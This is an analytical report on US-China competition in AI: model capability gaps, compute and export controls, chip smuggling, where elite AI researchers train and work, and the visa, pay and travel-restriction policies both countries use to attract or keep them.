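# US-China Competition over AI Researchers, Funding and Rhetoric, and Its Spread to Other Countries

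## The two leading AI powers and the signs of rising tension

The United States and China build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments treat AI as a source of economic and military strength. Companies develop most of the AI in both countries and compete for customers and the same small group of specialists, while the governments control immigration, exports and public funding. Observers usually judge whether tensions over AI are rising by looking at where researchers go, how each country funds AI, and how its officials talk about the other country.

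### Why these two countries

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of data on where AI development happens, places the United States and China "far ahead of everyone else". Model counts support this. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter in the yearly survey by Stanford University's AI institute, lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The count covers models hand-picked for advancing the state of the art, drawing many citations or having historical importance, and a model with authors in two countries can count twice. It gives a fair idea of which countries are active but is a poor way to compare their best models.

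Analysts measure the gap between the two countries by comparing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Epoch AI combines measures of ability into a single score, and by that score an American company has held first place since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets similar results. In its July assessment, CAISI (2026) rated GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. The gap was smaller on hacking tasks, where GLM-5.2 roughly matched an Anthropic model from February. CAISI had earlier put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind.

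The gap looks smaller in percentages than in months. The best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*. In October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) and called it the lowest on record. The two figures almost certainly use different scales, since 3% would not be a record low after 2.7%. Both are consistent with a lag of several months, because gaining a few points at the top of a scale may take half a year. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

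Most of the strongest American models are closed, meaning the company keeps the model on machines it controls and customers send requests to it. Many Chinese developers instead publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers a model acquires in training) anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. A company can cut off a customer of its closed model, but it cannot take back a model that other people have already downloaded. CAISI also points out that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones in capability by only about four months, by Epoch AI's measure.

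China also has more companies competing in AI. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American companies at the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and dozens of Chinese ones with competitive models. One of them is the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. Gul argues that if one or two Chinese developers failed, China would still be near the front. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether any Chinese company can overtake the three American ones.

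The two countries differ most in compute, the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) calls compute "a critical input" at every stage. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute in 2026 as Nvidia, its American rival. China still ranks far above the rest of the world in compute used for large models. The writer Dror Poleg tallied Epoch AI's model database and found that the two countries together account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models.

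American export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, software or knowledge abroad, account for part of China's shortage. The best-known ones date from 7 October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, describes them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Sellers needed a licence to send certain advanced chips to China, or to send any item covered by the rules to a Chinese supercomputer project. To limit China's ability to make such chips itself, the bureau also required licences for equipment bound for advanced chip factories there. Factories with Chinese owners faced a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials would normally refuse the licence. The bureau also limited the help that American engineers could give those factories.

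Chips are still smuggled into China despite such controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of all Chinese compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some of this traffic appears to go through third countries, which can draw them into the competition. In 2024 and 2025, for example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Washington has also loosened its controls at times. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, estimates that a January 2026 rule could allow the sale of up to a million chips to China.

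Researchers are much more evenly spread between the two countries than chips are. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* studied papers accepted at NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, and found that three quarters of their authors work in the United States or China. Which country has more depends on which researchers are counted. The United States has a wide lead in money, as it does in chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. This limits how much compute the Chinese companies can buy from their own income.

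Military planners watch civilian AI because the same chips and models have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its 2022 rules by citing China's use of advanced computing for weapons design, battlefield decisions, logistics and autonomous systems. Commercially available models can also attack computer networks. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

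### Main events, 2017 to 2026

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national AI plan in July 2017 to make China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. The plan, available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), acknowledged that China had far too few top specialists and lacked major original results in basic theory and high-end chips. The US government restricted China's access to such chips five years later.

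- July 2017: China's State Council issues its AI development plan.
- June 2020: The US government suspends entry for certain students and researchers from China.
- October 2022: The US Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a low-cost model that shakes stock markets worldwide.
- July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*.
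- December 2025: President Donald Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its H200 chips to China.
- January 2026: The Commerce Department puts that decision into a rule, with case-by-case licences.
- July 2026: Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3, close in ability to the best American models.
- September 2026: Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, hold a summit at which AI is on the agenda.
- November 2026: The two leaders discuss AI again, in Shenzhen.

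### Reading the signs

Indicators of tension between two states are observable numbers or dated acts that tend to rise and fall with the tension, which people cannot observe directly. The talent indicator covers where researchers train and work, and what governments do to attract, hold or exclude them. The funding indicator covers public and private money, and the rhetoric indicator covers statements, especially those by officials. Export controls fit none of these neatly but are closest to funding, because they limit what money can buy.

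The level of competition is different from a change in it. Two countries can compete hard at a steady level for a decade, so a high figure for a single year doesn't show whether tension is rising. In the case of chip controls, the January 2026 rule loosened restrictions by opening a path to sales that the US government had blocked, but they remained much tighter than in September 2022, before the October rules existed. The latest change alone would therefore suggest that relations were improving, even though the level of restriction would still suggest that they were bad.

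Competition also differs from hostility. Competing states try to outdo each other, while a hostile state tries to make the other do worse or treats its progress as a danger in itself. The same statistic can reflect either, or something else. For example, more Chinese AI graduates now stay in China, and Carnegie Endowment says this is likely because the Chinese industry has more jobs for them and US visa rules have become tighter. Only the visa rules relate to relations between the governments, and even they may have domestic causes. A government may turn away Chinese engineers because it wants less immigration in general or wants to protect local graduates from competition for jobs.

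For talent, a useful test of escalation is whether a government has newly stopped people from moving, or made it harder for them to move, because of their connection to the other country. The American suspension of June 2020 clearly meets this test because it named China. A Chinese order that kept AI engineers from travelling to the United States would also meet it. A company's pay offer would not, however large, and neither would a fall in arrivals alone. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, but that figure includes people from all countries, and they had many reasons to stay away.

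Funding totals are even weaker evidence of rising tension. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 alone, while federal contracts and grants for AI came to about $20.4 billion over the twelve years to 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026). Most investors want a return and would want one even if China had no AI industry, so a boom in data centres can come entirely from commercial demand. Smaller, more specific measures are stronger signs, such as a subsidy whose stated purpose is to replace the other country's chips, a ban on investing in its companies, or a rule that keeps its models out of government offices. Spending counts as escalation when a government raises or redirects it because of the rival. That reason has to appear in a law, a budget or an official's explanation, because otherwise the motive is a guess.

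Rhetoric is easy to produce and common, so a test for rising tension has to be stricter about who is speaking. The State Council's 2017 plan used the language of a competitor, calling AI "a new focus of international competition" but also endorsing open-source sharing and a part for China in global research. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) took a different tone in a November report on Chinese models in the American economy. The chairmen opened with the line "The United States has seen this movie before" and compared the models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, which was cheap to install and costly to remove. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI could threaten the country's political security in the hands of "hostile forces", ABC News reported. He cited Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of models that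 could help attackers find weak points in software.

Rhetoric escalates when officials shift from describing the other country as a competitor to describing it as a threat. The shift is more significant if a law, budget or order follows. Finding a trend requires comparing statements from the same office over time, because a cabinet plan, a committee report and a security minister's article come from people with different jobs, and security ministers write about threats even when tensions are low.

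## Where AI researchers train, work and move

More of the world's top AI researchers now work in China than in the United States. China's share rose from 27% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, while the US share fell from 46% to 34%, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Yet most Chinese researchers who were already in the United States have stayed there, and American institutions still draw far more people from abroad than Chinese ones do.

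### How analysts count researchers

Nobody has a full list of AI researchers, so analysts build their own from papers, patents and online career profiles, and their totals vary widely. Digital Science, a research-data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a Washington Post article. Stanford HAI, using data from the talent-tracking company Zeki, counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, almost sixteen times Digital Science's figure, presumably because Zeki's definition is much looser.

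The main talent studies cover a smaller and better-defined group of "elite researchers", meaning people with a paper accepted at the NeurIPS conference. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, began the series with papers from the 2018 conference and repeated it for 2019 and 2022 before closing in 2025. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China published the 2025 edition in September 2026. Even within one conference, the share of work by Chinese-born researchers depends on where the cut-off is set. MacroPolo (2019) found that they did about 9% of the most elite work at the 2018 conference but about a quarter of the work in a broader upper tier.

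MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* defines a researcher's origin as the country of their first degree, and their workplace as the country where they are now. A Chinese citizen with a first degree from Michigan therefore counts as American in origin, and someone at Tencent's American office counts as working in the United States. Hong Kong counts as part of China. The sample includes doctoral students, so some people counted as working in a country are still studying there and may leave when they finish.

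MacroPolo chose conference papers over citation counts because citations are easier to distort. For example, survey articles collect many citations, and groups of authors can agree to cite each other. Citation-based studies also tend to give China a much larger share of AI research, so MacroPolo didn't arrive at China's lead at NeurIPS by picking the measure that favours China most.

For 2022, MacroPolo randomly sampled 186 papers and looked up their 867 authors on LinkedIn, personal websites and similar sources. It gave a margin of error of 7 percentage points, about what a sample of 186 people would have. This makes sense because co-authors often share an employer and so add little independent information.

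NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment traced the careers of 10,280 of those authors, or 40%. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the career histories came from OpenReview, the website where researchers submit papers to NeurIPS and enter their own histories. AI tools helped process the data, and people checked the results.

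A sample that large has little sampling error, but it may still be biased. Researchers who fill in a complete profile may differ from those who don't, and some profiles are probably out of date. Any comparison with 2022 also depends on the earlier sample of 867 authors.

### China's rise since 2019

The 2019 figures below come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), and the later ones come from the Carnegie Endowment. The last column is China's retention rate, the share of researchers with a first degree from China who now work in China.

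| Conference year | Authors traced | Working in China | Working in the US | First degree from China | China's retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 675 | 11% | 59% | 29% | 37% |
| 2022 | 867 | 27% | 46% | 46% | 57% |
| 2025 | 10,280 | 41% | 34% | 57% | 69% |

According to the more exact figures in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, China's share of the workforce rose by 13.5 points between 2022 and 2025, and the American share fell by 12.2. Both changes are well outside the 7-point margin. The starting point is somewhat uncertain, because Sheehan and Zhuang give different 2022 shares, 42% for the United States and 28% for China. Both sets of figures describe the same conference sample, so sampling error can't explain the difference, and the reason for it is unclear. Both sets show the United States clearly ahead in 2022.

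More than half of China's rise since 2019 came before the United States imposed chip controls in October 2022, since NeurIPS had already accepted that year's papers by then. Growth was also slightly faster in the first three years than in the next three. The later rules did not start this trend, though they may have affected the movement of researchers.

The American share fell even though the number of researchers in the United States grew. NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. Scaling up MacroPolo's sample gives roughly 12,000 authors for the 2022 conference, about 5,800 of them working in the United States and 3,400 in China. The same calculation for 2025 gives about 8,800 in the United States, an increase of about half, and 10,400 in China, about three times as many as in 2022.

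A separate count by The Economist found that the share of NeurIPS authors who had started out in China rose from 29% in 2019 to 51% in 2025, according to 凤凰网. This supports the trend, though 51% is lower than the Carnegie Endowment's 57%. Nine of the ten universities that had educated the most authors were Chinese. Tsinghua University in Beijing accounted for 4% of authors, compared with 1% for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the top American university.

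### More graduates or higher retention

China's share of the workforce can rise because Chinese universities educate more of the world's top researchers or because more of those graduates work in China. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all elite researchers who both graduated and work in China:

- 2022: 0.46 × 0.57 = 0.26, or 26%
- 2025: 0.57 × 0.69 = 0.39, or 39%

The product rose by 13.1 points, which is nearly all of the increase in China's share of the workforce. Raising the share of Chinese graduates from 46% to 57% while holding retention at 57% adds 6.3 points. Then raising retention to 69% adds another 6.8 points, so by this calculation retention explains 52% of the rise.

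The result depends on which change is applied first. If retention changes first, it applies to the smaller group of graduates from 2022 and adds only 5.5 points, or 42% of the increase. The growth in graduates then adds 7.6 points. The two calculations differ by 1.3 points, the product of the two changes (0.11 × 0.12), and there is no better reason to assign that part to one factor than to the other. Averaging the two orders attributes 53% of the increase to the growth in graduates and 47% to retention.

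"About half each" is as precise as the data allow. If the true Chinese share of graduates in 2022 was 50%, which is within MacroPolo's margin of error, retention would account for nearly 60% of the rise.

The half that comes from growth in the number of Chinese graduates mostly reflects education decisions China made long before the present rivalry over AI. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, more than three times the American number. Only the half that comes from retention could be a result of American visa rules, and better jobs in China also explain part of it.

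### Why the United States still gains

Almost everyone in China's elite AI workforce earned their first degree in China. Graduates of Chinese universities working in China made up 39% of the 2025 sample, and all researchers working in China made up 41%. Only about one in thirty of those working in China came from a university elsewhere. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) also describes China's weakness in recruiting from abroad.

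In the United States, by contrast, roughly two thirds of elite AI researchers took their first degree abroad. The country employs 34% of the elite researchers in the sample. American universities awarded first degrees to 13% of the sample, and 89% of those graduates stayed, so they make up about 12% of the sample.

Graduates of Chinese universities are the largest group of top AI researchers at American organisations. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* puts their share at 38% in 2022, and the Carnegie Endowment found that it has since risen by four percentage points. If both figures are right, Chinese universities have educated about 42% of these researchers, compared with about 34% for American universities. The rise could be due to chance, because only about 400 people in the 2022 sample worked in the United States.

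The Carnegie Endowment also reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China "in 2025". The arithmetic indicates that these figures cover whole careers rather than only moves made that year, so a researcher who left Beijing in 2005 counts as much as one who left last year. About 3,516 people in the sample work in the United States. Subtracting the net gain of 2,145 leaves 1,371, or 13% of the sample, which matches the share with American first degrees. China's loss works out the same way.

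China now has more AI researchers than the United States because it educates so many and keeps more than two thirds of them. The United States still attracts more people and is far ahead in net gain, which compares the number of researchers working in a country with the number educated there. Neither figure measures how many researchers moved recently, which would be the best evidence of a change in relations.

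The share of Chinese-origin researchers who go to the United States fell from 56% in 2019 to about 25% in 2025, one sign that the American pull has weakened. The 2025 figure comes from combining the Carnegie Endowment's figures with the 2022 baseline.

The most quoted comparison of movement between the two countries is much less reliable. In 2025 there were 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. The 2022 sample contained only about 140 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States, so the 46 to 1 ratio is probably based on just three Americans in China. A fourth would have lowered it to about 35 to 1. The 2025 ratio is much more reliable because it is based on around 50 Americans. Movement is clearly very lopsided, but the data can't show that it has become less so.

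Timing may also distort the retention rates. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas* groups 10,969 researchers by the year they finished their doctorates and finds that those who return to China tend to do so seven to ten years later. Recent groups are much larger, with 1,480 people in 2025 against 164 in 2015, so many Chinese researchers abroad haven't yet reached the stage when researchers tend to return. If they follow the older pattern, China's retention rate will keep rising even without new policy in either country. The Atlas covers only researchers with a Chinese affiliation, so it leaves out people who went abroad and never came back.

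### Following the same people

Following a fixed group of researchers is a better way to measure whether they leave. MacroPolo's 2019 sample included 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions, and Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where they were in late 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere.

These six years included the pandemic, long visa delays and a series of US prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. Even so, the share who stayed is close to the roughly 90% of Chinese doctoral students who have historically remained in the United States long term. Because the sample is only 100 people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%, but a mass return to China would still have shown up in it.

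Many of the 87 who stayed have moved from universities into companies. Forty-one now work for American companies, more than half of them at the seven largest technology firms. Another 40 are professors, and the remaining six are doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers.

The few who left include some influential people. Five became professors at leading Chinese universities, two took senior posts at large technology companies and two founded startups. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua and then at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He started Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, in 2023.

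The main limit of the follow-up is that it covers only people who were in the United States by 2019. It would not include someone who finished a first degree in Beijing in 2022 and never applied to an American university. New arrivals could therefore have fallen steeply even though a high share of the people already there stayed, and Sheehan and Zhuang suspect that they have.

### DeepSeek's authors

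Conference papers miss much of the work done inside AI companies, which often keep their best methods secret. The people who do this work may also have different backgrounds from conference authors. The Economist found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, far below the share among NeurIPS authors in the United States.

DeepSeek is easier to study because it has published papers on its main models with long lists of authors. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) uses OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, to trace the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers through the institutions listed for them. Of the 201 with usable data, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions and 49 had been at an American one at some point. Most of the 49 had spent just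 one year in the United States.

In June 2026, the Hoover Institution published an update by the same two researchers that added DeepSeek's next two papers and brought the total to 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, down slightly from 55.2% a year earlier. The share with American experience rose from 24% to 30%, or 80 researchers.

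This is good evidence that a Chinese company can build strong models with staff trained largely in China. But the team's core is more international. Of the 31 people who are authors on all seven papers, only ten have careers entirely within China.

Zegart and Johnston also conclude that the United States has a retention problem, since 70% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Their sample can't support that conclusion because people who work on a Chinese company's papers mostly live in China. Those with American experience would mostly be returnees even if nine in ten Chinese researchers stayed in the United States permanently. The follow-up of 100 researchers avoids this problem because it began with people who were still in the United States.

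The career data also appears to contain errors. The American institutions listed for DeepSeek's authors in the 2025 study include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre in Texas and the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen. OpenAlex has probably confused some authors with other people of the same name. That would add foreign experience the authors never had, so the true share with purely Chinese careers may be higher than 53.5%. On the other hand, a degree abroad that led to no publication would be missing from OpenAlex.

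Not all of the 197 people credited on the V3 model were researchers in the usual sense. Thirty labelled data, and 17 worked in business and compliance.

### The reported 89% fall in moves to the United States

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists among its main findings that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. The data are less clear than this wording, because the research chapter shows only net flow (arrivals minus departures). On its chart, the 12-month rolling average for the United States peaks at 324.6 in 2022 and falls to 26.0 in 2025.

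A country's net gain can fall sharply without any change in arrivals. If 26 is 89% below the 2017 level, that level was about 236. For example, a country with 300 arrivals and 64 departures has a net gain of 236. If arrivals stay at 300 and departures rise to 274, the gain drops to 26. The chart therefore supports the conclusion that the American net gain has shrunk by about nine tenths, but it doesn't show how much of that came from fewer arrivals and how much from more departures.

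Using 2017 as the starting year also obscures that the net gain rose to a peak in 2022 and then fell quickly. It is still positive and is the largest of any country in the data.

The figure also provides very little information about China, because Zeki identifies talent outside China and the chart's 21 countries do not include it. A sharp fall in the American net gain from the rest of the world matters to American companies and universities, but it doesn't measure movement between the US and China. It also doesn't contradict the Carnegie Endowment's net gain of 2,145, because that number covers whole careers.

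### South Korea, Singapore, India and Europe

About a quarter of elite AI researchers work outside the United States and China, as in 2022, but some of the other countries have done much better than others.

South Korea keeps 77% of the elite researchers it educates, the second-highest rate in the Carnegie Endowment's study, after 89% for the United States. Its leading technical university, KAIST, rose twelve places to third among the world's institutions, behind Peking University and Tsinghua. Google ranked first in 2022. In MacroPolo's version of this ranking, each accepted paper earns one point, split equally among its authors and credited to their institutions, so a high rank shows where the work was done rather than where the researchers studied.

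Singapore has two universities in the top twenty. The National University of Singapore climbed from 25th to 13th and Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th. Stanford HAI counts 109.5 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants in Singapore, just behind Switzerland and well above the 64.8 in the United States. But more of them left Singapore than arrived in 2025, and the same was true of South Korea. The net losses were small, at 2.6 for Singapore and 1.8 for South Korea, compared with a net gain of 26 for the United States on the same scale.

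India has 50,460 AI authors and inventors in Zeki's data, second only to the United States, but no institution in the Carnegie Endowment's top thirty. Its share of elite researchers fell by two points after 2022, a change too small to be sure of. India had the largest net outflow in Zeki's data in 2025, at 16.9. That is far smaller than in earlier years, and ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) suggests that Indian researchers are staying home because the United States has become harder to enter. The Carnegie Endowment's finding that a smaller share of Indian talent now works in the United States fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

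Europe keeps only 60% of the elite researchers it educates, a smaller share than China. ETH Zurich and the University of Oxford both dropped out of the top institutions in 2025, but the Carnegie Endowment found Europe slightly more attractive as a place to work than in 2022. In Zeki's data, Britain had a net gain of 5.2, second only to the United States, while Germany had a net loss of 2.4.

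## Visas, pay and travel bans used to win and keep researchers

The US government influences the movement of AI researchers mainly by deciding who may enter the country and leaves recruitment to companies and universities, while China's government recruits scientists abroad itself. Since early 2026, China has also reportedly required some leading AI specialists at private companies to ask permission before they travel. There is little evidence on what these measures achieve, partly because several are new and the pandemic and China's growing job market affected the same people.

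### American visa rules

The main American restriction aimed at Chinese researchers is Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020. It bars Chinese citizens from entering the United States for graduate study or research if they have studied at, worked for or received money from an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy", meaning the transfer of foreign technology to the Chinese military. Undergraduates and permanent residents are exempt. Consular officers apply the rule case by case, and the State Department has not published a list of the organisations, so applicants can't easily tell in advance whether their university counts.

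The department revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation in its first three months. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the proclamation would keep out 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who started American graduate courses in science and engineering each year, or 16% to 26%. The share of Chinese-origin elite AI researchers who go to the United States fell by more than half between 2019 and 2025, so the proclamation probably explains only part of the decline. It could explain more if it excludes a larger share of AI students than of other science and engineering students, which is possible because the Chinese universities closest to the military are strong in engineering and computing.

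The H-1B visa lets American employers hire foreign specialists. In September 2025, Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new petition for a worker outside the country, up from a few thousand dollars. The order was to last twelve months unless he extended it. It is weak evidence of tension with China because it covered all nationalities and fell most heavily on Indians, who receive about 70% of H-1B approvals, compared with about 12% for Chinese citizens.

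A company that pays a researcher $1 million a year can absorb the H-1B visa fee, but for a university hiring a postdoctoral researcher on $65,000, the fee exceeds a year's salary. In October 2025, immigration officials decided that employers don't owe the fee when a foreigner already in the country switches from a student visa, so Chinese researchers who take an American doctorate and then join an American company can usually avoid it. Since February 2026, the government has also given applicants with higher wages for their occupation better odds in the annual H-1B draw, which favours AI companies. The Straits Times reports that the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, though this applies much less to those who come as students than to those recruited directly from abroad.

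US policy on Chinese students has changed direction more than once. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party ties or in critical fields. Three months later, Trump said 600,000 Chinese students could come, more than twice the number then enrolled. The number of Chinese students in the US, across all subjects, fell from about 372,000 in 2019/20 to 266,000 in 2024/25, according to the Institute of International Education's Open Doors survey. About three quarters of that drop came in the first two years, when the pandemic closed borders, so the overall drop is a poor measure of visa policy's effect.

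### Pay and share awards

American AI companies compete for researchers mostly with money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Meta had made offers that large for only a few senior posts. Moves between American companies don't change the balance with China, but high pay may help explain why so few Chinese-origin researchers have left the United States.

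Companies use share awards to keep staff as well as attract them. Employees typically earn the shares in stages over about four years and lose the rest if they leave early. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so their value to staff depends on whether the company buys them back or lists on a stock exchange. Moonshot AI's founder, Yang Zhilin, told staff at the end of 2025 that average incentive awards would double in 2026 and that the company would buy back more share options. Z.ai and its rival MiniMax listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The effect of these awards is hard to separate from that of the many new AI jobs in China.

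### China's offers to scientists abroad

China introduced the K visa on 1 October 2025 for young foreign graduates and researchers in science and technology. Applicants don't need an invitation from a Chinese employer, whereas the US H-1B visa requires an American employer to file a petition for the worker. The announcement drew complaints online in China, where youth unemployment was close to 19%.

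China's national science foundation also runs a grant programme that gives young researchers one to three million yuan (about $140,000 to $420,000) if they leave a job abroad for a full-time one in China. A similar earlier programme, Young Thousand Talents, is one of the few measures whose results researchers have studied closely. Shi, Liu and Wang reported in *Science* in 2023 that it had attracted good scientists but not the very best. Those who came later published more than similar scientists who stayed abroad, mainly because they had larger teams and more funding.

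Researchers submitted their NeurIPS 2025 papers in May 2025, almost five months before China's K visa existed, so the scarcity of foreign-educated researchers in the country's elite AI workforce doesn't show that the visa has failed.

### Exit bans in the September 2026 regulation

China's new exit rules are part of a wider State Council regulation on travel in and out of the country. Premier Li Qiang signed it to regulate border crossings and protect travellers' rights and national security, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). The State Council adopted it on 22 July, and it took effect on 15 September (Mok, *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit*, 2026). Many of its 19 articles concern travel warnings, false visa documents and the agencies that handle applications.

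Article 4 of the State Council's exit and entry regulation sets out when officials may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country. The table follows the official text in Xinhua's *受权发布丨国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026) and the English version in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

| Reason for the ban | Who decides | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
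| Unlawful activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department or the government of the person's home province | Six months to three years after returning to China |
| Breaking export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | Not stated |

Under the official text, the clause on technology applies only to people who have broken a rule, a condition that some news reports leave out. *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (New Indian Express, 2026), for example, describes exit bans on people "deemed to endanger" industrial or technological security. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, conclude that officials can't use the clause against someone only because of their job or employer.

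Officials still have wide discretion. They need to find only that a violation "may" endanger security, and the ban has no maximum length. A violation can also be easy to commit by accident. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether cloud storage, remote access, a portable device or even a conversation could count as sending controlled technology abroad. Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, but they may skip this where notice could affect national security, which could easily include cases about sensitive technology.

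The clause also builds on China's exit and entry law, in force since 2013, which already allows State Council departments to stop citizens from leaving on national security grounds. *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), from the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC, treats the regulation as a clear legal basis for bans even where nobody has broken a specific export law. This reading is broader than the technology clause alone supports, but close to what the 2013 law already allowed. The main change for technology workers is that the government has now named breaches of export and technology rules as a ground for a ban.

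The regulation doesn't mention AI or the United States. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expected it to affect mainly batteries, solar panels and rare earths, industries in which foreign companies have hired Chinese engineers to build competing plants. Song and Guan list AI among the fields where companies should take particular care.

No data yet show whether the rules have kept know-how in China. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told the news agency AFP that outsiders will learn how China uses its "wide remit" only once there are actual cases.

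### Travel approvals for AI staff and their families

The reported travel approvals for AI specialists began months before the regulation and appear to go further, because they apply to people who have broken no rule. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that government agencies had started requiring people in advanced AI work, at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval for overseas trips if the agencies considered them strategically important. The report relied on anonymous sources, and the government has published no rule or list of names that would show how many people need approval.

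Chinese officials reportedly choose whose travel to restrict by their importance to national technology priorities and not only by job title, and those affected include startup founders, senior researchers and executives (Business Today, *China clamps down on overseas travel for top AI executives*, 2026). Some researchers have had to hand their passports to their employers, a practice that The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* traces to DeepSeek earlier in the year. China has long held the passports of some academics, public employees and managers of state companies, according to Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026), but extending this to private AI companies is new.

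On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also need approval to travel, even for short trips, if officials consider the executive's work critical to national security. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the report, stresses that this is not a blanket travel ban on executives or their relatives. It is unclear whether the requirement covers the families of all restricted specialists. Two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had already told several people to get approval for family trips, and officials plan to add more names over time, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

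China had already tried similar measures on rare earth specialists. According to Asia Times, trials in parts of the country included advance applications for family travel and a three-year ban on joining similar companies overseas. Controls on relatives make it harder for a specialist to emigrate with the whole family. That may be part of their purpose, though no official has publicly given that reason for the AI measures.

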